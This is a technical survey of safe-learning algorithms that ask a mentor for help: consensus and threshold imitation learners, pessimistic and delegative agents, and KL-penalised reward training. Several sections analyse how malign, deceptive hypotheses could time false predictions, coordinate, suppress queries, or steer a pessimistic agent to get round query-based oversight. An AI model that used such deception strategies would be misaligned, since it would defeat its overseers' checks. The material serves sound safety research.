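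The rule saves queries by letting the other hypotheses outvote a lone dissenter. At the start, a malign hypothesis with a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup> can't force a query by itself, because the other side leads by far more than ε. Malign hypotheses can force queries one at a time only after most of the other weight is gone. The rule doesn't help with Christiano's hard case, in which the bad hypotheses hold almost all the weight. If they are malign, ε has to be close to 1, and the learner may again need as many as 999 queries for 1,000 hypotheses.

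Now let δ be 2<sup>−110</sup> and keep ε at 2<sup>−10</sup>, so that ε/δ is 2<sup>100</sup>. The first phase still takes about ten queries, but the second may take about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. At a billion replies a second, the second phase would then last 40 trillion years.

Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the question of how many queries are needed when humans are predictable. He was less sure that ε/δ is small, and he worried about the computation needed to run so many hypotheses at once.

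### Where the threshold rule is weaker than full consensus

Under the consensus rule, any output matches the true hypothesis. Kosoy's rule guarantees only that an output matches what the honest hypotheses would choose by a weighted vote, in which the others may outvote the true one.

With ε at 0.1, the threshold rule can fail on the fatal combination of drugs. Suppose the true hypothesis, with a weight of 0.1, predicts "not safe". A crude but non-malign hypothesis with a weight of 0.85 predicts "safe", as does a malign one with a weight of 0.05. "Safe" leads by 0.8, so the learner outputs it and the customer dies. The same would happen without the malign hypothesis. A consensus learner would have asked the pharmacist because the hypotheses disagree.

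Only the third assumption rules this out. Kosoy found it plausible but wanted a formal justification for it. One reason to believe it is that honest mistakes aren't timed to do the most harm. But simple honest rules tend to fail on unusual questions, and an unusual combination of drugs may well be a dangerous one. If the learner sees replies only when it asks, it also never discovers the mistake and will give the next customer the same answer.

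Malign hypotheses can make matters worse by suppressing a query. Suppose ε is 0.05, and honest hypotheses with a weight of 0.48 predict "safe" while other honest hypotheses with a weight of 0.47 predict "not safe". That gap is small enough that the learner would ask. But if malign hypotheses with the remaining 0.05 also predict "safe", the lead grows to 0.06 and the learner outputs "safe". Malign hypotheses can't produce an answer that the honest majority rejects, but they can influence which of the majority's mistakes reach the customer.

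The designers have to estimate ε as well as δ, whereas Cohen and colleagues need only an estimate of w. In the pharmacist example, the malign hypothesis had a weight of 0.6 and the other two had a combined weight of 0.4, so its lead was 0.2. The learner would output "safe" if the designers estimated ε at 0.1, but would ask if they estimated it at 0.6. Overestimating ε is safer than underestimating it, but doubling the estimate doubles the number of queries that malign hypotheses can force.

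### If the human's answers are random

Kosoy thought that dropping her simplifications was mostly a technical matter. Cohen had a slightly different intuition. If every query probability is 0 or 1 and the probabilities tend to zero, the queries must eventually stop. Probabilities between 0 and 1 can shrink toward zero forever while the expected number of queries keeps growing, and the proved bound for the imitation learner also allows this.

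Christiano expected the rule to generalise to random answers, with the number of queries growing to the order of ε²/δ². When answers are random, malign hypotheses could cause harm through small shifts in probability, without making a prediction that a single answer refutes. For a ratio ε/δ of 2<sup>10</sup>, his formula gives about a million queries instead of about a thousand, and for 2<sup>100</sup> it gives about 10<sup>60</sup>.

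He didn't derive the formula, but a similar square applies to KWIK learners with noisy replies, whose queries quadruple when the permitted error is halved. If the pharmacist says "safe" half the time and a malign hypothesis predicts "safe" with 51% probability, it takes about 35,000 replies on average to make that hypothesis 1,000 times less likely than the truth.

When answers are random, it also matters how closely the learner's risk matches the demonstrator's. Christiano wanted to use such predictors in a large tree of simulated people who consult one another, where small increases in risk multiply. If each of 1,000 steps makes a catastrophe 1% more likely, together they multiply the risk by about 21,000. If each adds only 0.1%, they multiply it by about 2.7. In a tree of N answers, each answer can therefore increase the risk by a fraction of only about 1/N. Christiano expected the number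 of queries to grow at least in inverse proportion to the permitted increase, and Cohen doubted that anything better was possible.

### How much more weight malign hypotheses have than the truth

Under either formula, the number of queries depends on how much longer the true hypothesis is than the malign ones. Each extra bit in the true hypothesis doubles ε/δ. A billion queries are enough for a difference of about 30 bits if the answers are predictable, and about 15 bits if they are random and Christiano's conjecture is right.

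Christiano gave significant probability to the shortest honest and malign hypotheses differing in length by 100 bits or more. If the hypotheses are a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one part in ten billion, and he would have been surprised if their lengths were that close. He made an exception for programs that keep their skills strictly separate from their values, so that replacing the goal changes very little else.

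Cohen replied that a high ratio doesn't by itself force many queries. If a single malign hypothesis has n times the weight of the truth, one query still stops it when it first disagrees with the truth. The learner needs n queries only if the weight is spread over n hypotheses that first disagree with the truth at different times. Christiano answered that padding can produce these hypotheses. If a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there are about 2<sup>100</sup> ways to add bits to it before it becomes longer than the truth.

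Cohen accepted this, but it works only if the padding bits change when the program turns. Programs that differ only in meaningless bits make identical predictions, so one reply rules them all out. Christiano did mention that the added bits could be useful, and 100 bits are enough to specify 2<sup>100</sup> different moments.

Cohen's best guess was that the honest hypothesis is shorter than the malign one. A malign program has to compute the truth to gain weight and also compute when and how to deceive, so the part that computes the truth should be simpler than the whole program.

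Christiano objected that part of a program can be longer than the program itself. For example, a few lines of code can generate a much longer table of the first million digits of pi and then use it. Similarly, a short program might work out a detailed model of a human, much longer than the program, and run it. Cohen would answer that an honest program could use the same shortcut. Christiano thought this was the hard step, because if it always worked, designers could use the shortest hypothesis and would need no further protection.

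That was Cohen's main view, and he studied malign hypotheses in case it was wrong. He then tried a regress argument. Suppose that for any true hypothesis, some malign one ends up with more weight. If the data came from that malign hypothesis, a second malign one should outweigh it, then a third, and so on. Christiano replied that the first malign hypothesis wins by replacing a bad prior with a better one, and that there is no reason for the same gain to occur twice.

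### Kosoy's attempt to change the prior

Kosoy looked for a prior under which the ratio would stay small. A hypothesis about the physical world must specify the laws of physics and the bridge rules for reading the learner's data out of that world. A malign simulation may need fewer bits for the bridge rules because its inhabitants care only about decision-makers. This point helped change Wyeth's mind.

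Her proposed prior builds a hypothesis by drawing a program from the universal prior and passing the program's output through a randomly generated finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed number of states. The number of states comes from a distribution that often gives very large values. The program is meant to supply the physics and the automaton the bridge rules, which can be long if they are easy to compute. Because every hypothesis has a large allowance for bridge rules, an attacker should gain little by shortening them.

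Christiano had considered something similar but saw a problem with "giant" universes that perform every possible computation. An attacker could use such a universe and let the bridge rules select the right computation. Kosoy replied that this selection would make the hypothesis much less probable. To pick out a program of length n, the random machine has to contain a particular structure of about n states, which has a probability of roughly m<sup>−n</sup> if the machine has m states in all. For n = 100 and m = 1,000, that is 10<sup>−300</sup>, while a 100-bit program has a weight of about 10<sup>−30</sup> under the universal prior. A benign hypothesis that needed a large and very specific bridge rule would be penalised in the same way, so the proposal depends on such rules being small.

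Christiano found the approach frightening because a designer who misses one flaw in the prior leaves a gap for an attacker. His examples of where a flaw could be were the choice of programming language and the way a learner should reason about its own place in the world. He preferred to aim for a learner that notices whatever an attacker inside one of its hypotheses would notice. For example, if attackers simulate only important decisions, the learner should also care more about those decisions.

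Kosoy thought most flaws would affect ε and δ alike. A biased prior favours simulated universes that fit the bias, so attackers who evolved there would tend to share that bias and aim at the wrong targets.

She also argued that if the laws of our universe have a much shorter description inside a malign simulation, then we are almost certainly living in one and have bigger problems than AI risk. If they don't, the ratio can't be large. Christiano objected that this argument requires the priors people write down to match what they really believe. Kosoy later wrote in a note added to the argument that she had been wrong.

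### Whether malign hypotheses would turn at the same time

The learner can manage even a large ratio if many malign hypotheses make wrong predictions at the same time, since a single reply then removes them all. The table shows roughly how many queries the learner needs if each reply removes a given share of the remaining malign hypotheses, or one hypothesis when that share is less than one.

| Share removed by each query | Starting from 2<sup>10</sup> malign hypotheses | Starting from 2<sup>100</sup> |
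|---|---|---|
| Half | 11 | 101 |
| A tenth | 54 | 650 |
| A hundredth | 330 | 6,500 |
| One at a time | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |

Cohen expected a fair share of malign hypotheses to start making false predictions at similar times, because some moments are much better for deception than others. They also have different goals, so they need different false predictions. When several make false predictions at once, the trusted source's reply contradicts all of them.

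Christiano doubted that competent deceivers would be so careless. A false prediction helps a deceiver only if the learner might not ask, and the learner will almost certainly ask at a moment that many deceivers choose. If the chance of discovery is 99.99% at the best moment and small at some lesser one, a deceiver does better to choose the lesser one.

Cohen compared the malign hypotheses to firms in a competitive market. If they turned at different times, the queries would wear down the people who answer them, which would help the malign hypotheses that remain. But a hypothesis that turned early would not benefit, because the reply would remove it. Wearing people down is therefore a public good that no single malign hypothesis has a reason to contribute to.

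Christiano then considered a limit on queries. Suppose people will answer at most about a billion queries and there are 2 billion competent malign hypotheses. Among the 2 billion most damaging moments, the learner must have at most an even chance of asking at some. The malign hypotheses can choose those moments to deceive it, so the expected harm is at least half of what the 2-billionth most damaging moment allows. He acknowledged that the argument wasn't fully formal.

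Cohen answered that the learner doesn't have to decide in advance when to query, because it asks whenever a plausible hypothesis actually turns and makes a false prediction. A malign agent can reason about whether the learner's threshold α is low enough to keep an honest hypothesis in the plausible set, in which case any false prediction triggers a query. The agent could still hope that others will turn first and that the operators will quietly raise α after the billionth query, but then it and all the others would wait.

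Both arguments seem right under their own assumptions. Christiano's applies if people stop answering at some point. Cohen's learner has no such limit, so malign hypotheses can win only if the operators lose patience and change the rule. Cohen preferred to think about what share of steps people would tolerate as queries, and on that view a delay is also a partial success. For example, a billion queries spread over a trillion steps would interrupt one step in a thousand.

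### Whether they could cooperate

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, asked why the deceivers couldn't coordinate. If they agreed to turn one at a time, each would force a query, and there would be as many queries as in the last row of the table.

Cohen pointed out that malign hypotheses cannot communicate, and each gets only one chance. If two of them cooperate, a third benefits just as much without giving anything up. Some hypotheses will certainly behave like the third, so cooperators would have to help everyone, which he thought was a bad choice under any decision theory. Hubinger replied that some hypotheses do cooperate, whether or not their reasoning is sound, and he expected them to win in the long run. Cohen compared the situation to fruit on public trees, where people who wait for it to ripen lose it to those who eat it slightly early.

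Hubinger also had in mind a different kind of cooperation. Malign hypotheses that start out with more weight than the truth could imitate it perfectly until the learner stopped consulting the true hypothesis, and then all attack at once. As in the earlier example of 10<sup>10</sup> hypotheses, the outcome depends on α. Cohen answered that the learner never stops consulting the true hypothesis if α is low enough, and stops early if α is high. When α is low enough, a joint attack is the kind that takes the fewest queries to defeat, because one reply from the trusted source ends it.

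Another commenter noted that malign agents might help one another without any agreement, because one might rather see another take control than have the designers end the experiment. Cohen thought this possible but uncommon, since a world run by a stranger with different goals would probably be worth little more to the agent than a world run by us. He expected hypotheses with such preferences to have much less total weight.

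The size of the reduction matters a great deal. If one malign hypothesis in 1,000 would turn alone, a ratio of 2<sup>30</sup> leads to about a million queries, which people might be able to answer, instead of a billion. A ratio of 2<sup>100</sup> still leads to about 10<sup>27</sup> queries.

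## Planning agents that hand control to a mentor

An imitator copies a person, so its worst outcomes are roughly that person's. A planning agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going, and picks the actions it predicts will bring the most reward. It may predict that an action its mentor never takes would bring more. Trying the action would test this prediction, but if the prediction is wrong, the mistake may be impossible to undo.

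### Traps

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a two-state example. An agent receives a reward of 1 on every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a trap, a state where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. In a mirror-image world, action a leads to the trap and b is harmless.

An agent that doesn't know which world it is in must still choose on the first step. If it takes action a with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other. In at least one of the two, it therefore loses about half or more of the available reward on average. Theorists call this shortfall regret, defined as the expected total reward of a reference policy minus the agent's. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the reference here is the best one possible. Theorists usually want regret to grow more slowly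 than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. No algorithm can achieve that in both worlds.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the same difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem and classify the ways researchers deal with it. The most common is to assume that good behaviour later can make up for any mistake, or that the agent restarts at regular intervals. Some researchers score the agent only on how well it acts from its current state. An agent in Hell then gets a perfect score, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees usually explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is unacceptable for a spacecraft or an operating theatre if no simulation captures everything that can go wrong.

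Designers can also give the agent enough knowledge in advance to avoid every trap, or give it a person to ask.

### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst plausible case. Its hypotheses are world-models, programs that take the history so far and an action and give probabilities for the next observation and reward. It has a separate collection of hypotheses about how the mentor acts. Each collection can be any countable set that contains the true hypothesis. The designers choose a number β between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent does the following.

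1. It updates its posterior weights. Every observation counts for the world-models, but only the mentor's own choices count for the mentor-models.
2. It adds world-models to the plausible set, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds β.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any plausible world-model gives. The value is the expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent selects the policy whose lowest value is highest, and calls that number Y.
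4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world.
5. It draws a random positive number Z, for example between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, the agent follows the policy it selected.

Suppose the agent orders stock for the pharmacy, β is 0.95, and a new supplier has made an offer.

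| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of the usual supplier | Value of the new supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |

The plausible set contains models 1 and 2, with a combined weight of 0.97. The worst case is 0.5 for the usual supplier and 0.1 for the new one, so the agent itself would choose the usual supplier. A planner that averaged over all three models would get 0.57 for the usual supplier and 0.66 for the new one, so it would switch.

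Now suppose the agent is certain that the mentor would switch. If it draws model 1, X is 0.9, and the agent defers if Z is below 0.4, which happens 20% of the time. If it draws either of the other models, X is at most 0.1 and it doesn't defer. The total chance of deferring is 14%.

The plausible models make very different predictions about the new supplier, which makes the agent cautious, but it usually still acts without asking the mentor. It asks when the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan, and it then sees the result of something it would never have tried.

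Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance, both of which hold with probability 1. The probability of deferring tends to zero, and the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's:

lim inf (V<sub>agent</sub> − V<sub>mentor</sub>) ≥ 0,

where V is the true value from the current point onward. Neither result comes with a rate, and there is no bound on the total number of queries, not even one like the finite sum of cubes for the imitation learner. Cohen and Hutter point out that traps make regret bounds impossible in environments as general as theirs.

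The comparison also starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has bankrupted the pharmacy still meets the guarantee if the mentor couldn't do any better with a bankrupt pharmacy. Plaut and colleagues therefore class this guarantee with others that don't account for earlier errors, and a separate safety theorem has to rule out the bankruptcy.

### Events that have never happened before

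The theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise cheaply from the history, such as the pharmacy running out of insulin. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w<sub>E</sub>.

Here w<sub>E</sub> is the prior weight of the false world-model that matches the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

Until E happens, the doomsayer and the true model make identical predictions, so no observation changes the ratio between their weights. The true model's weight is unlikely ever to fall far, for the same reason as in the imitation learner. If β is close enough to 1, the doomsayer therefore keeps enough weight to stay in the plausible set. Any policy about to cause E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses another policy, or defers to the mentor if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

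The designers only need a class of world-models rich enough to include E's doomsayer, so they don't have to describe E or even think of it. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by using all the world-models that run within some limit on time and memory. A doomsayer has the same form as the malign hypotheses that consensus learners have to stay safe despite, but the pessimist's safety depends on keeping some hypotheses of this form.

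With β at 0.95, the bound gives no guarantee unless the doomsayer's prior weight is above 0.05. If the weight is 2<sup>−100</sup>, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be below 8 × 10<sup>−33</sup>. As with the imitation learner, the mentor can act alone for a while first, which should raise the weights of the true model and its doomsayers. But each event has its own doomsayer, and for any given β some events take so long to describe that the guarantee doesn't cover them.

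A β close to 1 can make the planner so pessimistic that it stays within the mentor's repertoire, losing the advantage of being able to try actions that no imitator would. Cohen and Hutter prove that, if a program can recognise when the agent does something the mentor would never do, the probability that the agent ever does so goes to zero as β approaches 1. They also cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

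The agent can still do better than the mentor while staying within the repertoire. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at every step, and heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2. The agent's long-run share of heads is above one half for every β, so an observer testing whether the coin is fair will at some point become 99% sure that it is biased. This would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

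The coin example and the safety theorem together reveal a loophole. A program can easily check whether the observer is 99% sure, so if β is close enough to 1, the agent almost certainly won't cause the observer to become that confident. But the observer always reaches that confidence, so the mentor must almost always cause it, by flipping heads when the agent has deferred and the observer is nearly convinced.

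The agent might likewise run the insulin stock down to the last box and then defer to a mentor, who sells it to the next patient. The mentor would never have let the stock get so low, but under the theorem, the event counts as the mentor's.

### How a malign world-model can steer the pessimist

The pessimistic agent gives a malign hypothesis more influence than the consensus rule does. A malign world-model in the plausible set can't raise any plan's worst-case value, but it can lower that value for every plan except the one it favours.

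| World-model | Value of the usual supplier | Value of a bad supplier |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Malign | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Worst case | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The agent now prefers the bad supplier and may choose it without asking anyone. As long as it avoids the usual supplier, it does not test the malign model's forecast that using that supplier would lead to ruin.

Queries can eventually expose the malign model. Suppose the mentor would use the usual supplier and the true model has half the posterior weight. When the agent draws the true model, X is 0.6, and the agent defers if Z is below 0.45. This happens on about 11% of steps. The mentor then orders from the usual supplier, and if the ruin doesn't follow, the malign model loses weight. The performance result implies that the steering can't keep the agent below the mentor's level in the long run.

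The doomsayers also limit the damage the malign model can do. If an event's doomsayer is in the plausible set, a plan that would cause the event for the first time has a worst-case value of zero, so the malign model can't make the agent follow it. The agent is less protected against harms that have happened before, because the history has already refuted their doomsayers. "A second fatal mistake" is a new event with its own doomsayer, but the event takes slightly longer to describe.

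A malign model can also make the agent defer to the mentor by predicting zero reward for every plan. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some small positive number, and prove that the agent then defers for this reason only finitely often.

Their algorithm is tractable only for very simple classes of world-models. They hope that approximations will preserve the results in practice.

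### Delegating when an action may be unsafe

Kosoy's agent aims to match the best possible policy, which may be much better than the mentor's, but the analysis requires a much simpler world. This world is a finite Markov decision process (MDP), meaning that it has finitely many states and actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent sees the current state and knows the reward for every state. Each of its N hypotheses describes how the world works and how the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, behaves.

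An action is safe if it doesn't reduce the reward the agent could still obtain in the long run. Kosoy requires that, in every state, the advisor never takes an unsafe action and takes a long-run optimal action with a probability greater than some ε. An advisor who chooses uniformly at random among five safe actions meets both requirements when ε is 0.19.

1. The agent gives every hypothesis the same weight and divides time into intervals of T steps.
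2. At the start of an interval, it draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the weights, and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action in the current state. If so, it delegates the step to the advisor. Otherwise, it takes the action.
4. It updates the weights on the new state and, if it delegated, on the advisor's choice. It discards any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.
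5. If it discards the hypothesis it drew, it spends the rest of the interval taking actions that every remaining hypothesis allows the advisor, and delegates when there are none.

The check in step 3 is a consensus rule, but Kosoy's agent requires its hypotheses to agree only that the advisor might take an action, whereas an imitator requires them to agree on what the demonstrator would do. Suppose a customer's prescription is out of stock, and every hypothesis allows that the advisor might phone the doctor or send the customer to another pharmacy. The agent can then try either, even if the hypotheses disagree about which works better. If one hypothesis says that the advisor never substitutes another medicine, the agent won't do so on its own.

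This setting also avoids the problem of harmless actions that add up to a disaster, which Kosoy later noticed with the threshold rule. In the unlocked medicine cabinet example, the state would record that the cabinet is open, and a safe advisor never leaves while it is open, so the agent doesn't either. Safe actions can't add up to a trap, because each one preserves the best reward still available.

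### What delegation teaches

Let H be the planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent, and let A be the number of actions. If H is long enough, the regret as a share of the maximum reward is at most

C · [N<sup>6</sup> · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1)]<sup>1/4</sup> · H<sup>−1/4</sup>,

where C is a constant and τ measures how much a mistake can cost when it isn't fatal. The number of delegations grows as H<sup>1/4</sup>. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on the regret share falls to a tenth and the number of delegations grows about tenfold. Going from 10 hypotheses to 100 raises the regret limit about 38 times.

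The agent delegates only a limited number of times because each delegation provides information. It delegates an action because the advisor would never take it under some hypothesis, but would take it with probability above ε under the hypothesis the agent drew. Both hypotheses have weight at least η, since the agent has discarded all lighter ones. Observing the advisor's choice therefore provides, on average, information of order at least ηε about which hypotheses are true. The agent starts with only ln N units of uncertainty, so it delegates at most about ln N / (ηε) times.

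With N = 10, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, Kosoy's inequality limits the average number of delegations to about 60,000. The chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), or 0.9%. Reducing η to 0.0001 lowers that bound to 0.09% but raises the limit on delegations to about 600,000. Choosing the imitation learner's threshold α involves a similar trade-off.

An agent that delegated every step would be safe but might never get good results. If every action is safe, for example, an advisor who picks at random meets Kosoy's conditions, and an agent that always delegated to that advisor would never earn more reward than random choice does. The agent learns which actions are safe from the advisor and uses its own observations to learn which are good.

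While the true hypothesis remains on the list, a malign one can't lead this agent into a trap, because the agent takes only actions that the real advisor might take. A malign hypothesis can make the agent delegate, but the information argument limits how often. Whenever the agent draws a malign hypothesis, that hypothesis also determines which safe actions the agent takes until the interval ends or the agent discards it. The regret bound already includes the reward lost this way.

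This protection depends on the assumption that the advisor never takes an unsafe action. Suppose the advisor makes a fatal slip once in a million decisions. The hypotheses that describe the advisor correctly then give the slip a positive probability, so the check in step 3 may allow it. If the slip is the best action under a malign hypothesis, the agent may take it every time it draws that hypothesis. The imitation learner can't magnify rare errors this much, because while the true hypothesis stays plausible, the learner can at most double the probability of an action at each step.

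### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Both agents so far do Bayesian calculations over whole models of the world, and these calculations are intractable unless the models are few or simple. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set out to avoid them in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, their agent sees an input, such as a customer's purchase, and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities for the actions taken is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

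The aim is for both the total regret and the share of steps with a query to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. The usual standard requires only that the average loss per step approach zero, which would allow any number of catastrophes.

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answer to other inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", meaning that an action the mentor took on one input is almost as good on a similar input as what the mentor would do there. The chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L times the distance between the inputs, for some constant L.

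They prove that this is not enough. For any algorithm whose share of queries goes to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor never would. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

Suppose there are a million inputs, L is 1, and the agent may ask 1,000 questions. Suppose also that the range from 0 to 1 is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and that in each one a coin flip determines which of two actions is always safe. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, the steepest rise that local generalisation allows. An answer in one section gives no information about any other.

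The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there. It takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, with an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000.

In the proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of queries but more slowly than T. Each wrong guess becomes less dangerous as the sections shrink, but the number of wrong guesses grows faster.

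### When asking for help works

The counterexample works only if the mentor can follow any pattern of safe actions across the sections. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class Π that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. Learning theorists have two standard measures of whether a class is learnable in this sense.

- The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers.
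- The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the inputs can force on the best learner, if some policy in the class is always right.

The class of rules "safe up to a dose of t", where t is any number between 0 and 1, has a VC dimension of 1. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always ask about a dose between the highest one known to be safe and the lowest one known to be unsafe.

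The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or both a finite VC dimension and smooth inputs. Smooth inputs come from distributions that never concentrate too heavily on any small region, so an adversary can't choose them precisely. The algorithm's parameter ε shrinks as T grows, and n is the input dimension.

1. Before it starts, the agent replaces Π with a finite set of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy the same weight.
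2. At each step, with a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor as a random check and reduces the weight of every policy that gave a different answer.
3. On all other steps, it draws a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and looks at the action this policy proposes.
4. It searches its stored examples for the nearest input on which the mentor took that same action. If the distance is greater than ε<sup>1/n</sup>, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it as a new example.
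5. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The random checks limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test limits how much each one can cost. For one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, the recommended ε is 0.0001. Without constants and logarithms, this allows about 100 mistakes, each of which adds at most L/10,000 to the risk, or 0.01 L in all. If d is the dimension of the class and 1/σ is the greatest concentration that smooth inputs may have, the full bounds are of order

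regret: (dL/σ) · T<sup>−1/(2n+1)</sup> · log T

queries: T<sup>(4n+1)/(4n+2)</sup> · ((d/σ) · log T + D<sup>n</sup>),

where D is the largest distance between any two inputs. Both the regret and the share of steps with a query go to zero. For inputs with many dimensions, they do so extremely slowly.

### Distance instead of disagreement

Apart from its random checks, this agent asks the mentor when the input is unfamiliar, not when its hypotheses disagree. It asks even when every policy proposes the same action, if the mentor has never taken that action on a similar input. When the policies disagree on a familiar input, it follows one of them at random.

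Asking about unfamiliar inputs helps when all the hypotheses are wrong in the same way. For example, the KWIK learner whose two rules ignored age never asked about the child buying aspirin. With a distance test, it would have asked if the input recorded age and the distance measure gave age enough weight. The bound on the number of mistakes still requires the mentor's policy to be in Π.

A malign hypothesis can do more harm when the agent acts despite disagreement. Suppose the malign hypothesis that predicts "safe" for the fatal combination of drugs has a weight of 0.6. Suppose also that the pharmacist recently called a purchase safe that differed in only one drug, and that the distance measure treats the two purchases as near neighbours. Unless a random check falls on this step, the agent draws the malign hypothesis with probability 0.6. If it does, it finds the familiar neighbour and says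 "safe", whereas a consensus learner would ask the pharmacist.

A malign policy can therefore choose the output on familiar inputs. Local generalisation excludes the fatal case only by assuming that the pharmacist's answer to a similar input can't be far wrong. Where that assumption holds, the regret bound also covers malign policies, because they can't predict which steps the agent will check at random, and they lose weight each time a check catches an error. Where it fails, nearly identical inputs can need opposite answers, and a malign policy would choose to err on those inputs.

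The 2025 follow-up gives an example from medicine. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good representation of the input has to place the two far apart. The agent only needs a reliable way to measure how far a new input is from the stored ones, not the representation itself. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Plaut and colleagues show that if any deviation from the mentor could be fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes, which is impossible even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

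### From single decisions to irreversible paths

In the 2024 model, the agent only tries to avoid catastrophe, and regret compares its performance with the mentor's on the same inputs. The follow-up covers MDPs with infinitely many states, where the agent must also earn reward and its actions determine which states it reaches. There, regret compares the agent's performance on its own path with the mentor's on the path the mentor would have taken from the same starting state. For example, if the mentor reaches the Heaven state and the agent reaches the Hell state, regret over T steps is T − 1.

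The algorithm is nearly the same as before. Local generalisation now also applies to movement between states, so copying the mentor's action from a similar state must lead to nearly the same distribution of next states. The proof splits regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have and the loss from acting worse than the mentor in the states the agent does reach.

The agent never observes the probabilities of catastrophe, so they can't affect its behaviour. Its guarantee therefore holds for every allowed set of these probabilities at once, including sets built from the chances of moving between states. If the agent's total regret in avoiding catastrophe is at most R, its regret in reward is at most (T + 1) · R.

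For n-dimensional inputs, the bounds on regret and queries both grow as T<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>, ignoring constants and logarithms. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states when some errors are irreversible. The table shows the share of a million steps on which the leading term of each query bound would allow a query.

| Dimensions of the input | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
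|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

The number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. The follow-up suggests that giving the agent a set of the mentor's past decisions at the start would remove the need to cover the whole space with queries.

The agent also learns nothing from rewards, so it cannot find out where it could improve on the mentor. Kosoy's agent can, but only in a world with finitely many states and a short list of hypotheses.

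Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The finite set that replaces Π can be enormous. For a VC dimension of 10 and ε = 0.0001, the 2024 paper's upper bound on its size is about 10<sup>56</sup> policies, and the agent must keep a weight for each. The follow-up also assumes that the agent can measure distances between states perfectly. This amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody yet knows how to build one.

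## Cautious imitators and harm estimates as limits on a stronger agent

Developers of language models limit reward-seeking agents by using an imitator instead of a mentor or a list of world-models. They first train a model to predict text that people wrote, so that it imitates those people. They then train the model for reward and subtract a penalty that grows as it moves away from the original imitator.

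### Penalising distance from an imitator

The reward usually comes from a second model, which learns from people's preferences to score responses. This reward model makes mistakes, and an agent that pursues the score alone may learn to exploit them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual remedy, which is to train the agent to maximise the average of

reward − β · KL(agent ‖ base).

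The base is the imitator, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, here in nats, is the same measure of evidence as in the imitation learner's guarantees. Each nat multiplies by about 2.7 the odds that the agent, not the base, was choosing. If the agent always gives a response that the base gives one time in 1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the base would never give that response, the divergence is infinite, and no finite reward can offset the penalty.

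Some other measures of distance lack this safeguard. Total variation distance measures how much probability the agent has moved, but not where. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could sell a fatal combination of drugs 1% of the time even if the base never would. In their 2024 paper on limiting stronger agents, Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the base perfectly copies a trustworthy person.

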